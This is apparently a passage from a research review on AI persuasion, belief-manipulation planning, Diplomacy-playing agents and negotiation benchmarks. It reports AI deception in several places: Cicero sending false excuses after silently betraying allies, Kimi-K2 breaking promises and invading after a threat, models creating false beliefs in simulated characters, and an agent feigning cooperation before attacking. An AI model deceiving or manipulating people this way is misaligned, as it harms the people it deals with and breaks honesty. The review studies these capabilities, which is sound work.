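Passing the test would not prove much about understanding. A short program could win every game by opening with two fixed questions and checking the 16 possible combinations of the four missing facts, without any general idea of what a belief is. This matters less to a forecaster than to a psychologist, because the forecaster can still use the finding that o3, left to itself, acted before getting the information it needed. A resident's assistant with the same habit would send nine councillors the same leaflet without first finding out what each of them knew.

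The experiments with human targets have weaker data. Many targets began by choosing a proposal that did not fit the values the game attributed to them, and Moore and colleagues excluded those games. This removed 182 games from the role-playing experiment and 224 from the one with real preferences, leaving 184 and 146. o3's 94% success rate comes from 17 wins in the 18 games that remained after 65 were excluded, and its 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 99%. Its 43% rate in the hidden condition comes from 10 wins in 23 games, with an interval of about 26% to 63%.

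Some comparisons change with the method of analysis. With real preferences, o3's lead in the revealed condition just missed significance after a correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.051). When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3's leads in both the revealed and hidden conditions became clearly significant, but o3 no longer did significantly better with revealed preferences than with hidden ones. The larger dataset is not necessarily better, because some targets in the restored games may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start.

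Human persuaders did not significantly outperform o3 with human targets in any of these analyses. It is therefore fairly well established that o3 can persuade people without asking them much, but not that it persuades them better than humans do when the targets' wishes are hidden.

### Newer models and training

o3 is now 20 months old, and there appears to be no published rerun of the game with a newer model. The closest is Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, who had GPT-5 persuade people and asked them to rate their agreement after every message. About half of the participants barely moved. The rest moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back. This timing is what one would expect if GPT-5's success did not depend on learning about each person, but the experiment did not control what GPT-5 knew about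 them, so it cannot settle the question.

Newer agents may still be poor at inferring what others want. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in bargaining identified their partner's top priority only 51% of the time.

Training might fix this. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model to persuade simulated people, each of whom had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. After every reply, the simulated person answered three yes/no questions, including whether the persuader had understood what really worried them. The training rewarded the persuader for improving the answers.

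In 120 new scenarios, the model trained with feedback after each message won full agreement 52.5% of the time. The best of five untrained models, which included the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, did so 25.8% of the time. A model rewarded only for the overall result reached 35.8%, so the feedback after each message helped substantially. A developer can provide such feedback in simulation, and the model might then use the skill on real councillors.

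That last step is uncertain because the simulated people were language models. Moore, Goodman and colleagues found that ordinary language models are unrealistic targets for persuasion. In their work, a deliberately naive persuader could move an ordinary model in the intended direction when a more realistic simulation moved the other way. Liu and colleagues gave their simulated people detailed rules for resisting, which should help, but they would need to test the trained model on real people to know whether it had learned to understand people or only to succeed in the simulation.

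### Changing beliefs without talking

The resident can also change what a councillor believes by arranging what she sees. A visit to the depot after heavy rain might make a stronger case for the park than any argument about flood protection. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can plan this way.

Their task reverses the Sally test. The model receives goals about what should be true and what characters should believe, and it must achieve them by moving people and objects between rooms. Characters believe only what they have seen. Suppose Olivia should end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. If it moves the laptop before Olivia leaves,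 she sees it go and the plan fails.

Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or involved beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Olivia thinks the laptop is in the break room. The 600 tasks were set in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues tested six models, and 40 people from Prolific did 15 tasks each. The human participants used a click-and-drag display, because people had done unexpectedly badly with text alone in a pilot, and they had to pass two practice tasks first.

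In 440 of the tasks, at least one character had to end up with a false belief. The models also answered ordinary questions about who believed what in the same situations.

| | Created the required beliefs | Answered all the questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Humans | 54.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
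| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 7.3% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significantly different from them, and the other models did significantly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the questions but completed only a third of the tasks, so a test that asked models to describe beliefs would have been very misleading about which models could create them. Several leading models of 2025 had a large gap between understanding a situation and acting on it, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both, which is a reason not to treat o3's failure as a permanent feature of language models.

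Creating only true beliefs was easier, since a planner can often just let everyone watch. GPT-5 and Claude 3 Haiku each succeeded in about 88% of those tasks, and humans in about 89%. Claude 3 Haiku completed only one of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. Slater and colleagues see the greater difficulty of creating false beliefs as a good sign for safety, because it suggests that models are better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. But the gap between the two kinds of task was only about 8 percentage points for GPT-5, compared with about 35 for humans.

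GPT-5's results are consistent with o3's. In Slater and colleagues' task, the model knows where everyone starts and can work out what each character has seen, so it doesn't need to elicit any information. The task is therefore closer to the revealed condition of the MindGames persuasion task, in which o3 also beat people. Together, the studies suggest that by 2025 the best models could plan changes to someone's beliefs when they had the relevant information. There is much less evidence in either study that a model would seek out that information unprompted.

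The human comparison is also limited because the participants were online workers with one attempt at each task. An experienced campaigner might do much better. People's results varied less across the five settings than GPT-5's, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points compared with about 4. This small difference suggests that GPT-5's skill depends somewhat more on the details of the story.

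The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them, have no goals of their own and never tell each other what they saw. A real councillor, by contrast, may decline to visit the flooded depot or may bring the developer along.

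## Whether talk or strategy wins at Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe on the eve of the First World War. Each player needs help from rivals but hopes to win alone, so much of the game consists of making alliances and deciding when to break them. A good player has to influence several people with plans of their own over many turns, which makes Diplomacy much closer to strategic social planning than the persuasion experiments are.

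### How the game works

Each player controls one of seven powers. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centers. Each turn, the players talk, usually in private, and then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets. All the orders take effect at once, and the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. This version is called full-press Diplomacy. In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot talk and have to guess each other's intentions from the moves.

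Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains the four kinds of order. A unit can hold its position, move to an adjacent space or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of one, each support adds one, and luck plays no part. Suppose a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich. The attack fails if it is one against one. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports it, France takes Munich by two against one. But Italy has to write its order before seeing anyone else's, and it may have promised Germany the same support. France therefore has to persuade Italy, judge whether Italy is lying, and consider what Italy will do next year with a stronger France nearby.

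### How Cicero joined words to moves

Earlier Diplomacy programs had negotiated in a simple code for proposing alliances and moves. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, could chat in ordinary English. As Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues explain in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a planner chose Cicero's orders and passed them to a language model, which wrote messages to fit them. If the planner had chosen to move an army to Marseilles, the messages would reflect that.

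A filter then rejected any message that would put Cicero at a disadvantage. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a side effect in *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). When the planner decided to attack an ally, every honest message about the plan would have warned the ally, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero went silent. The next turn, Cicero often apologised for not seeing the ally's message in time, probably because human players commonly say this after a silence. The ally frequently accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, unless Cicero had already used it on them.

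Cicero's developers had trained it not to communicate false plans, but it evidently still gave false excuses. The silences also show that a system can benefit socially by not sending a message. A persuasion experiment would not measure this benefit, because the persuader has to keep talking.

### Winning without persuading

In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This did not show whether it won through its words or its moves. To find out, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with people from Diplomacy forums, who knew that some of their opponents would be AI. Each game had two to four humans, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Players had ten minutes per turn, and a game lasted about three hours.

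Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more about 1% of the time. Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average than humans playing the same power. The gap was largest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centers and humans 1.0, and smallest for Italy, where the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

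To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. For Cicero, they recorded the orders its planner had already chosen. Software then converted the messages into lists of moves. Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany then orders the fleet to Sweden, that counts as persuasion. It would not count if Germany had already planned to go there.

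Both humans and Cicero tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages.

| Sender and target | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages followed by a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people, and they still lost most of the games.

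Part of the gap in persuasion may be due to players rejecting advice that they suspected came from an AI. They became better at recognising Cicero as a game went on. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans, even though Cicero broke fewer commitments, according to the software. By their own account, they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% to each other. Telling people that a chatbot was an AI made little difference in the 2025 tuition experiment, but those participants were not competing with the chatbot.

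Cicero also made up for its low success rate by writing more, sending about 205 messages per seat while each human sent about 107. If both made suggestions in exactly 8% of their messages, Cicero succeeded about 1.4 times per seat and humans about 1.1 times, so Cicero was weak per attempt but not necessarily in total. Both counts are surprisingly low for a three-hour game about negotiation. Either players rarely changed each other's orders or the software missed much of their influence.

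### What the persuasion measure misses

Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the software's results with expert judgements on about 4,800 messages. About 81% of the persuasion it reported was real, and it found 72% of the cases that experts identified. Only 51% of the broken commitments it reported were real, so the low rates in the table are rough estimates.

Some of the errors came from converting English into moves. In one game, Turkey offered a deal if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if it lost Serbia. The software recorded Italy's reply as a promise to move to Serbia, then counted that promise as broken.

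The software also looked only for specific moves. In another game, Turkey proposed an alliance and Italy replied that it was open to working together against Austria. Italy was lying, but it had not promised a specific move, so the software had nothing to check. The software could look back only one message, so it was likely to miss agreements that players reached gradually.

The comparison starts again each turn, which is a more important problem for measuring planning. Suppose France spends 1902 convincing Italy that Austria is a threat. By 1903, Italy may already plan the attack France wanted, so when France suggests it, the software will record no persuasion. The measure is a reasonable test of one-shot persuasion within a turn but a poor test of alliance-building, which Wongkamjan and colleagues consider the hallmark of top human players.

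Some evidence suggests that Cicero was also weak at building alliances. In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players in general. But these are impressions, and most of the people who gave them had just lost to Cicero.

### How much the talking adds

To test how much Cicero's language contributed to its results, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran an ablation in which Cicero played 180 games against itself. Three of the seven copies could send messages, and the other four were silent. The three used ordinary English, messages limited to game actions, or random messages from old human games.

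The copies whose messages were limited to game actions did best, but they finished with only 0.2 more supply centers than those that sent random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Copies that wrote ordinary English did not do detectably better than those that sent random messages. Playing as France instead of Russia, an average power, added 2.8 centers (2.0 to 3.6).

This is strong evidence that Cicero did not need to talk to copies of itself, but weaker evidence that talk is unimportant with humans. Copies of Cicero accepted only 7% of each other's suggestions, so even excellent messages would have had little effect. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a much better test, which was to repeat their games against humans with a version of Cicero that could discuss only game actions. A player who draws France starts out better placed than a more skilful player elsewhere. That advantage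 comes from position, not skill at planning, so it supports the view that access matters more than either ability.

Cicero has also advised human players. For *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) collected 12 games with 41 human players. Each turn, software randomly gave each player Cicero's suggested moves, its suggested messages, both or neither. Players did best with both. Suggested moves alone seemed to help slightly, while suggested messages alone were associated with worse results. The differences were small, so more data could easily change this order. If the order holds, Cicero's messages were useful mainly to players who also had its suggested moves.

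Players who had never seen the game accepted about a third of the suggested moves but only 6% of the suggested messages. With both kinds of advice, they could compete with experienced players. Because they used the advice more for moves than for messages, this role would suit a model that plans well and persuades poorly.

In one game, the human playing Italy also chose a better person to talk to than the adviser did. Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, the adviser suggested excuses. The player ignored them and asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, to support the defence. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city. Better excuses might have made Russia less angry, but Turkey could supply the extra strength Italy needed.

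In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built an agent of the same name from a general language model, without using records of human games. They added its components one at a time and had three copies of each version play against four copies of Cicero.

| Components | Games won | Games in which it was defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Adding a model of other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
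| Adding sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Adding a negotiation method | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Adding memory of past games | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Adding practice against itself | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Sub-goals, such as containing a rival that is growing too strong, added 2.6 percentage points to the win rate, and the negotiation method added 0.5. The negotiation method helped more with survival, cutting defeats by 8 points. However, these numbers could depend on the order in which Guan and colleagues added the components. Sub-goals may help even without a good way to negotiate, but negotiation is unlikely to help an agent without clear goals. The opponents were also copies of Cicero, which rarely followed anyone's suggestions. The finished agent won slightly more often than Cicero.

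### Which tactics go with success

Human games can show whether players who negotiate in certain ways tend to do better. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to identify eight tactics in messages from an online Diplomacy site. They compared each player's use of these tactics with the number of supply centers the player gained or lost in the same game year.

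Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20. Reasoning, apologies and sharing information about other players were each at about 0.18. Compliments, reassurance and personal thoughts had weaker correlations, but all eight were positive. Even the strongest explains only about 6% of the variation in gains. Statistical models that combined the tactics predicted short-term success with about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

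Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers. This was still true when Li and colleagues compared players with the same number of supply centers, so the winners weren't using them more just because they were already ahead.

These results do not show that the tactics cause success. Players who wrote more used every tactic more, and they may also think harder about their orders. Success can also give players more to say. Someone with a promising attack needs to arrange support, and someone who has just taken a neighbour's territory has a reason to apologise. Controlling for the number of supply centers does not remove this problem, because two players with six centers each can have very different prospects. A better test would randomly assign players to use a tactic, much as Gu and colleagues randomly assigned advice.

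### Messages without words

Comparing games with and without messages does not fully separate social skill from strategy, because moves can also change what people believe. Zijlstra describes playing Austria in a game without messages against Diplodocus, another of Meta's agents. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Austria's home supply centers, which players would often treat as an act of war.

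Diplodocus then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units, although the support served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate, started working with Italy and left Austria slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

The moves worked much like a persuasive message, but Diplodocus may not have modeled Zijlstra's beliefs. It could have learned only that such moves tend to lead to good positions. This is one expert's memory of one game, but it shows that a system can gain someone's trust without being able to talk. A persuasion score would not measure this ability.

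### General models at the same table

Cicero's planner and language model were separate, so its results may not apply to a general model that does both jobs. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. The software describes the board in text, passes messages between players and lists legal orders.

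Each model in the main test played 20 games as France against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small, with games ending by 1925. A model's score combined how long it survived, how many supply centers it held and how early it won, if it did. In the scores Duffy and colleagues published in an earlier version in 2025, o3 ranked first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6. The fifth-placed model scored 39.0, and the margins of error were around three points, so the order at the top is uncertain.

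Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion separately. They created a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to improve those relationships. They told it which approach to use, such as reasoning, apologising or lying, and ran 20 trials of each. They counted it as a success if another power stopped rating Turkey as an "enemy".

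Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best. Apologies and lies worked better than reasoning or appeals to empathy and fairness, although lies succeeded only about 11% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini had no significant effect with any of these approaches. The target was always another small model, Mistral-Small, so people might respond very differently. A better rating also does not necessarily lead to a helpful order.

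Duffy and colleagues tested only three models as persuaders, and none of them appears in the published full-game ranking of 12. The persuasion test and the ranking therefore had different leaders, but this doesn't show that the abilities are separate. o3 and Kimi-K2 might have been the best persuaders if they had taken the persuasion test. Researchers would need to give the same models both tests to learn whether persuasion predicts success in the full game.

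Removing messages allows a more direct comparison. In games without messages (no-press), o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), but with messages it led by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships may have held o3 back by making it reluctant to attack its allies. Other players rated their relationships with o3 unusually well for a power with such a large army.

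Their explanation is plausible, but chance could easily produce the same pattern. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 shrank by about 2.5 points with messages, and the p-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.8 points for that change. The results show that o3 was better without messages, but not that messages removed its advantage.

Weak opponents also make the scores hard to interpret. Kimi-K2 broke about half its promises in the games that Duffy and colleagues checked, the highest rate of the four models they examined for this. In one game, it threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, with war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, and Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway. A stronger opponent might have kept its armies in place or found an ally.

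In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 agreed even though it could have defended the city. Russia took Constantinople, moved on Ankara and eventually eliminated Turkey. So a player can win territory through messages, at least against a model that gives in too easily. These are selected examples, so they cannot show how often that happens.

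The scores also depend on skills that have little to do with other players. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and smaller models often left their units where they were. When Duffy and colleagues gave Devstral-Small more examples of support orders and instructions that strongly encouraged attacks, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that GPT-5 also improved sharply with an aggressive prompt. A low score may therefore mean only that a model was too passive.

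### Training a general model on the game

Developers can also train a general model on Diplomacy. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two attempts to do this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Each attempt used 3,200 games, and the total cost was about $30,000. The model improved in only one of the attempts, so training on the game does not reliably produce a better player.

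The model was rewarded mainly for gaining supply centers, but it also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement turns. Fifty messages were worth as much as one captured center, whether or not anyone acted on them. An increase in talking during training would therefore be weak evidence that talking helped the model win.

Yan and colleagues looked for behaviour that changed during the successful attempt. Features that helped distinguish early games from late ones included eliciting information by asking questions, dividing the map into areas of influence and acting like Napoleon. They also used what they learned to rewrite an untrained model's instructions, which raised its score by 14.2%.

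This kind of training lets researchers test transfer directly. They could give the model the MindGames persuasion task and an ordinary persuasion experiment before and after it learns Diplomacy. If it became better at finding out what a target wants but no better at changing opinions, that would be good evidence that practice at planning does not necessarily improve persuasion.

### Why the board favours calculation

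Cicero is the clearest example so far of a system that does well in a contest among several people while persuading each of them less often than a human would. A model that wins over individual councillors but loses the budget vote would show the opposite pattern. Cicero's performance counts against the idea that a system must be an excellent persuader to get its way in a group.

But Diplomacy makes calculation unusually valuable. Everyone can see every unit, and the rules determine exactly what happens for any combination of orders. A planner can work out what France will gain if Italy keeps its promise and lose if Italy doesn't. The only important hidden information is what the other players intend, and they reveal their orders a few minutes later.

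o3's results illustrate how much this matters. It came first in the full-game ranking despite its failure against the rational bot in the hidden condition of the MindGames persuasion task. Diplomacy is more like the revealed condition, because the software gives each model the board, the legal orders and everyone's aim. The opponents and scoring were very different, so this is only a loose comparison, but it suggests that a good Diplomacy score can coexist with poor elicitation.

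Calculation can even help players judge what others tell them. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a method for flagging requests that may be deceptive. It uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well a player will do after a given set of moves. If Austria asks Italy to support an attack on Serbia, the method can compare how each country might fare. A councillor asked to delay the park vote has no such function for estimating the outcomes.

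The rules also prevent several of the most useful moves in politics. No player can change the number of centers needed to win, add a province or decide the order in which the others commit themselves. Gouverneur Morris could win support by changing which questions the Convention voted on and when, but a Diplomacy player cannot change the agenda. Players can also reach each other more easily than politicians can, because each player can message all the others.

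Diplomacy limits what honest persuasion can achieve. Two allies can both gain for a while, but only by taking territory from someone else, and each knows the other eventually wants to win. Councillors, though, can sometimes find a package that leaves almost everyone better off. An AI that is good at finding such packages might therefore benefit more from persuasion in a council than at Diplomacy, even if it plans less well in the council.

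In the park campaign, a planner like Cicero's would therefore be much more useful to a finance chair who already knows how her colleagues rank the options than to a resident who still has to find out.

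## What negotiation benchmarks add

Negotiators usually have to find out what the other side wants, a part of planning that Diplomacy doesn't test because players already know their rivals want to control the board. Negotiation falls somewhere between one-shot persuasion and strategic social planning. A good argument helps, but the result also depends on what each side would do if the talks failed, on preferences each side keeps private, and on terms that bind both sides once they agree.

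### Dividing a surplus and making it larger

Suppose the council is selling an old workbench from the bus depot. It will accept £60 or more, and a buyer will pay up to £100. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no sale, and the £40 gap is the surplus. At £90, the council gets £30 of the surplus and the buyer gets £10.

Negotiation researchers call dividing the surplus claiming value, and haggling over price does only that. The two sides create value if they find a term that is worth more to one of them than it costs the other. If delivery would cost the council £5 and is worth £25 to the buyer, including it raises the surplus from £40 to £60. At £105 with delivery, the council gets £40 and the buyer gets £20, so both do better than before. To find this deal, someone has to discover that the buyer has no van and would pay for delivery.

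Outside options matter too. If a second buyer offers £80, the first has to pay at least that much to get the workbench, even though nobody has changed her mind about it. A council officer who invented the second buyer could get the same result if she believed him, so persuasion can substitute for a real alternative.

### Whether good negotiators create value or claim it

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *PieArena*, a benchmark adapted from exercises in MBA negotiation courses. Two negotiators with private instructions exchange messages for up to six rounds. Some exercises concern only a price, while others cover several issues, such as the salary, start date and location in a job offer.

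To measure how well models create value, the researchers had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself. They compared the results with those of 23 pairs of business school students, who achieved an average of 87% of the largest possible surplus. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better, at 94% to 96%. Six models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80%.

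Different models then competed for shares of the surplus. Zhu and colleagues gave each model a skill score, adjusted for who spoke first and which role each model played. If two scores differ by *d*, the higher-scoring model should get a share of 1/(1 + e^−d). Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first and GPT-5 fourth when there were several issues, but GPT-5 ranked first and Claude Opus 4.5 11th when there was only a price. By this formula, GPT-5 would get about 46% of the surplus against Claude Opus 4.5 with several issues and about 69% with only a price.

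The top places in the several-issue ranking are uncertain, and the price ranking comes from one scenario, a homeowner haggling with a contractor. But Claude Opus 4.5's results are hard to explain with a single negotiating ability. It was among the worst at creating value when negotiating with a copy of itself, but among the best at claiming value from other models in a very similar job negotiation. Skill can therefore carry over unevenly even between similar two-party negotiations, as it did between topics in Google DeepMind's manipulation test.

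GPT-5 also negotiated with students. It took 60% of the surplus when they haggled over a property. In a job negotiation, which covered several issues, it took 46%, not significantly less than the students' 54%. The students had been coached on multi-issue negotiation just beforehand, so this result does not show that GPT-5 is weaker when there are several issues.

In a supply-chain study, models' general capability was more closely related to how much value they created than to how much they claimed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over the quantity and payment in a contract when only the buyer knew what demand would be. Three companies' flagship models achieved about 99% of the possible surplus, before any cost of delay, compared with 91% for the weakest models. How the surplus was split depended more on which company made the model. When models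 negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' flagships.

Liang and Xu also removed natural language, leaving agents to exchange only numbers. The buyer's share of the surplus rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini but fell with Google's stronger models. Words therefore affect how agents divide the surplus, but which side benefits depends on the model.

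### What a planning scaffold changed

Zhu and colleagues also tested a scaffold, extra software that guides a model's reasoning. Before each message, the model privately listed the offers so far, inferred the other side's priorities and limits, and then wrote a plan for the round, including which concessions to trade. The table shows how much of the possible surplus some of the models achieved when negotiating with copies of themselves.

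| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 95% | No |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% | No |

With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students. In a separate ablation, tracking the negotiation alone helped three of the 12 models, and adding the planning step raised this to six. The weaker models could apparently do much of the necessary reasoning but didn't do it unprompted, much like o1-preview in the MindGames persuasion task before it saw a worked example. The strongest models seem to do it without the scaffold. This supports the view that general progress improves planning, at least when there is one other party and the deal takes six rounds.

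With the scaffold, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations that were correct in several-issue negotiations fell from 80% to 57%, possibly because the model had more text to keep track of. When all the models had the scaffold, ERNIE 4.5 rose from 12th to 7th in the several-issue ranking but stayed last on price, where there is less to plan.

### What a deal rate hides

When two AI models reach a poor deal, an evaluator cannot easily tell which one was responsible. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the other side a program. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the program has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed rules use these to set the program's chances of accepting an offer, walking away or conceding. GPT-5.2 puts the program's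 decisions into words but cannot change them. Because the evaluators know everything about the program, they can calculate a near-optimal strategy and see where an agent departs from it.

Zhang and colleagues had 13 agents each play the same 1,800 price negotiations. The table shows some results for negotiations in which a deal was possible.

| Agent | Deals reached | Share of surplus | Error in beliefs about the program |
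|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 39% | None stated |

Twelve of the 13 agents reached a deal at least 95% of the time, so the deal rate hardly distinguishes them. In the workbench sale, Claude Opus 4.6's share would be worth about £28 and Doubao's about £21. The simple rule moves 30% of the remaining way to its reservation price with each offer. It ignores every message and still matches the best deal rate, so getting this program to agree requires no social skill.

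The agents were also too easily influenced. Some versions of the program sent messages that reflected its real stance, while otherwise similar versions sent uninformative ones. All 13 agents got less of the surplus when the messages were informative, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the loss was statistically clear for nine. Zhang and colleagues found that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure also made them play worse. Persuasion experiments do not test for this weakness, because the persuader has nothing to lose if the target is persuasive too. A resident's assistant could argue well and still be a poor planner if it gave up the playground after a friendly chat with the finance chair.

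The strongest agents' beliefs about the program's reservation price, urgency and stance were no more accurate after ten rounds than at the start, and sometimes less. More accurate beliefs did not necessarily lead to better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but got only a middling share of the surplus.

Zhang and colleagues then gave some agents the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have worked out from the conversation. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap to the near-optimal strategy, while revealing the program's actual reservation price, urgency and stance closed the whole gap. GPT-4o-mini still had 98% of its gap after being told the same facts. Claude Opus 4.7 could use facts it was given but made little use of probabilities. This is a serious limitation in politics, because the resident will rarely know for certain that a councillor has promised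 the depot to a developer, but she may well think there is a 30% chance.

Strong negotiators were also more willing to hold out than weak ones in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026). In 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, the model that got the largest share of the surplus and the most deals opened with ambitious offers and then conceded enough to reach a deal. The most accommodating model got the smallest share and the fewest deals when it was the buyer.

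Bergemann and colleagues had trouble teaching smaller models to do this. Training on example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them reach fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then led them to reach more deals again but lowered their share of the surplus, because the reward did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. This gives reason to doubt that persuasion training would transfer well to negotiation, since a developer who rewards a model whenever the target says yes could be teaching it to concede too much.

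Reaching agreement can also take too long. Liang and Xu's agents agreed 98.9% of the time but took an average of 3.0 rounds, compared with about 1.25 in theory. Under the study's assumptions about the cost of waiting, the delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the flagship models never did.

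### When the parties have to carry out the deal

Most of these benchmarks guarantee that the parties can do what they promise, but *TradeWar*, by Kong, Yang and Hou (2026), does not. Six simulated countries trade with each other for five years and negotiate once a year. Software turns signed agreements into tariffs and shares of imports, and the effects appear in later quarters. The final score is an index of economic health that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and progress towards trade targets.

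An agreement between two countries affects the others. If a country buys equally from two suppliers and then promises a third 30% of its imports, the first two drop from 50% to 35% each. Countries can also promise more than they can deliver. An exporter that can make 100 units but has promised 90 to one partner and 60 to another will deliver 60 and 40 if both have equal priority. The resident would have a similar problem if she offered the same grant money to two councillors.

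| Agent | Proposals accepted | Economic health | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28% |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 57.1 | 44% |
| The same, with memory | 80% | 60.2 | 55% |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 71% |

TACTIC, Kong and colleagues' own agent, keeps a profile of each partner, plans before negotiating and later compares what was agreed with what was delivered. Kong and colleagues argue that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of the agreements. Their results only partly support this, because the agreement rate ranks all five agents in the same order as the share of trade targets they met. But it understates the differences between the three agents that use a language model. Their agreement rates range from 75% to 85%, while the share of trade targets they met ranges from 44% to 71%.

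The reasoning agent was told to consider its targets, its partners' incentives and what a deal would probably deliver. It still signed agreements that were too vague to carry out or that the exporter could not fulfil. Memory of the current game helped a little. Neither agent had a way to learn from how its deals had turned out and use those lessons in the next game.

Kong and colleagues tested the value of these lessons over 20 games in a row. One version of TACTIC kept its lessons from game to game, while another had the same parts but kept nothing between games. Both averaged about 58 in the first three games. In the last three, the version that kept its lessons averaged 73.2 and the other averaged 65.2. The reasoning agent with memory, which also kept nothing between games, averaged 62.5.

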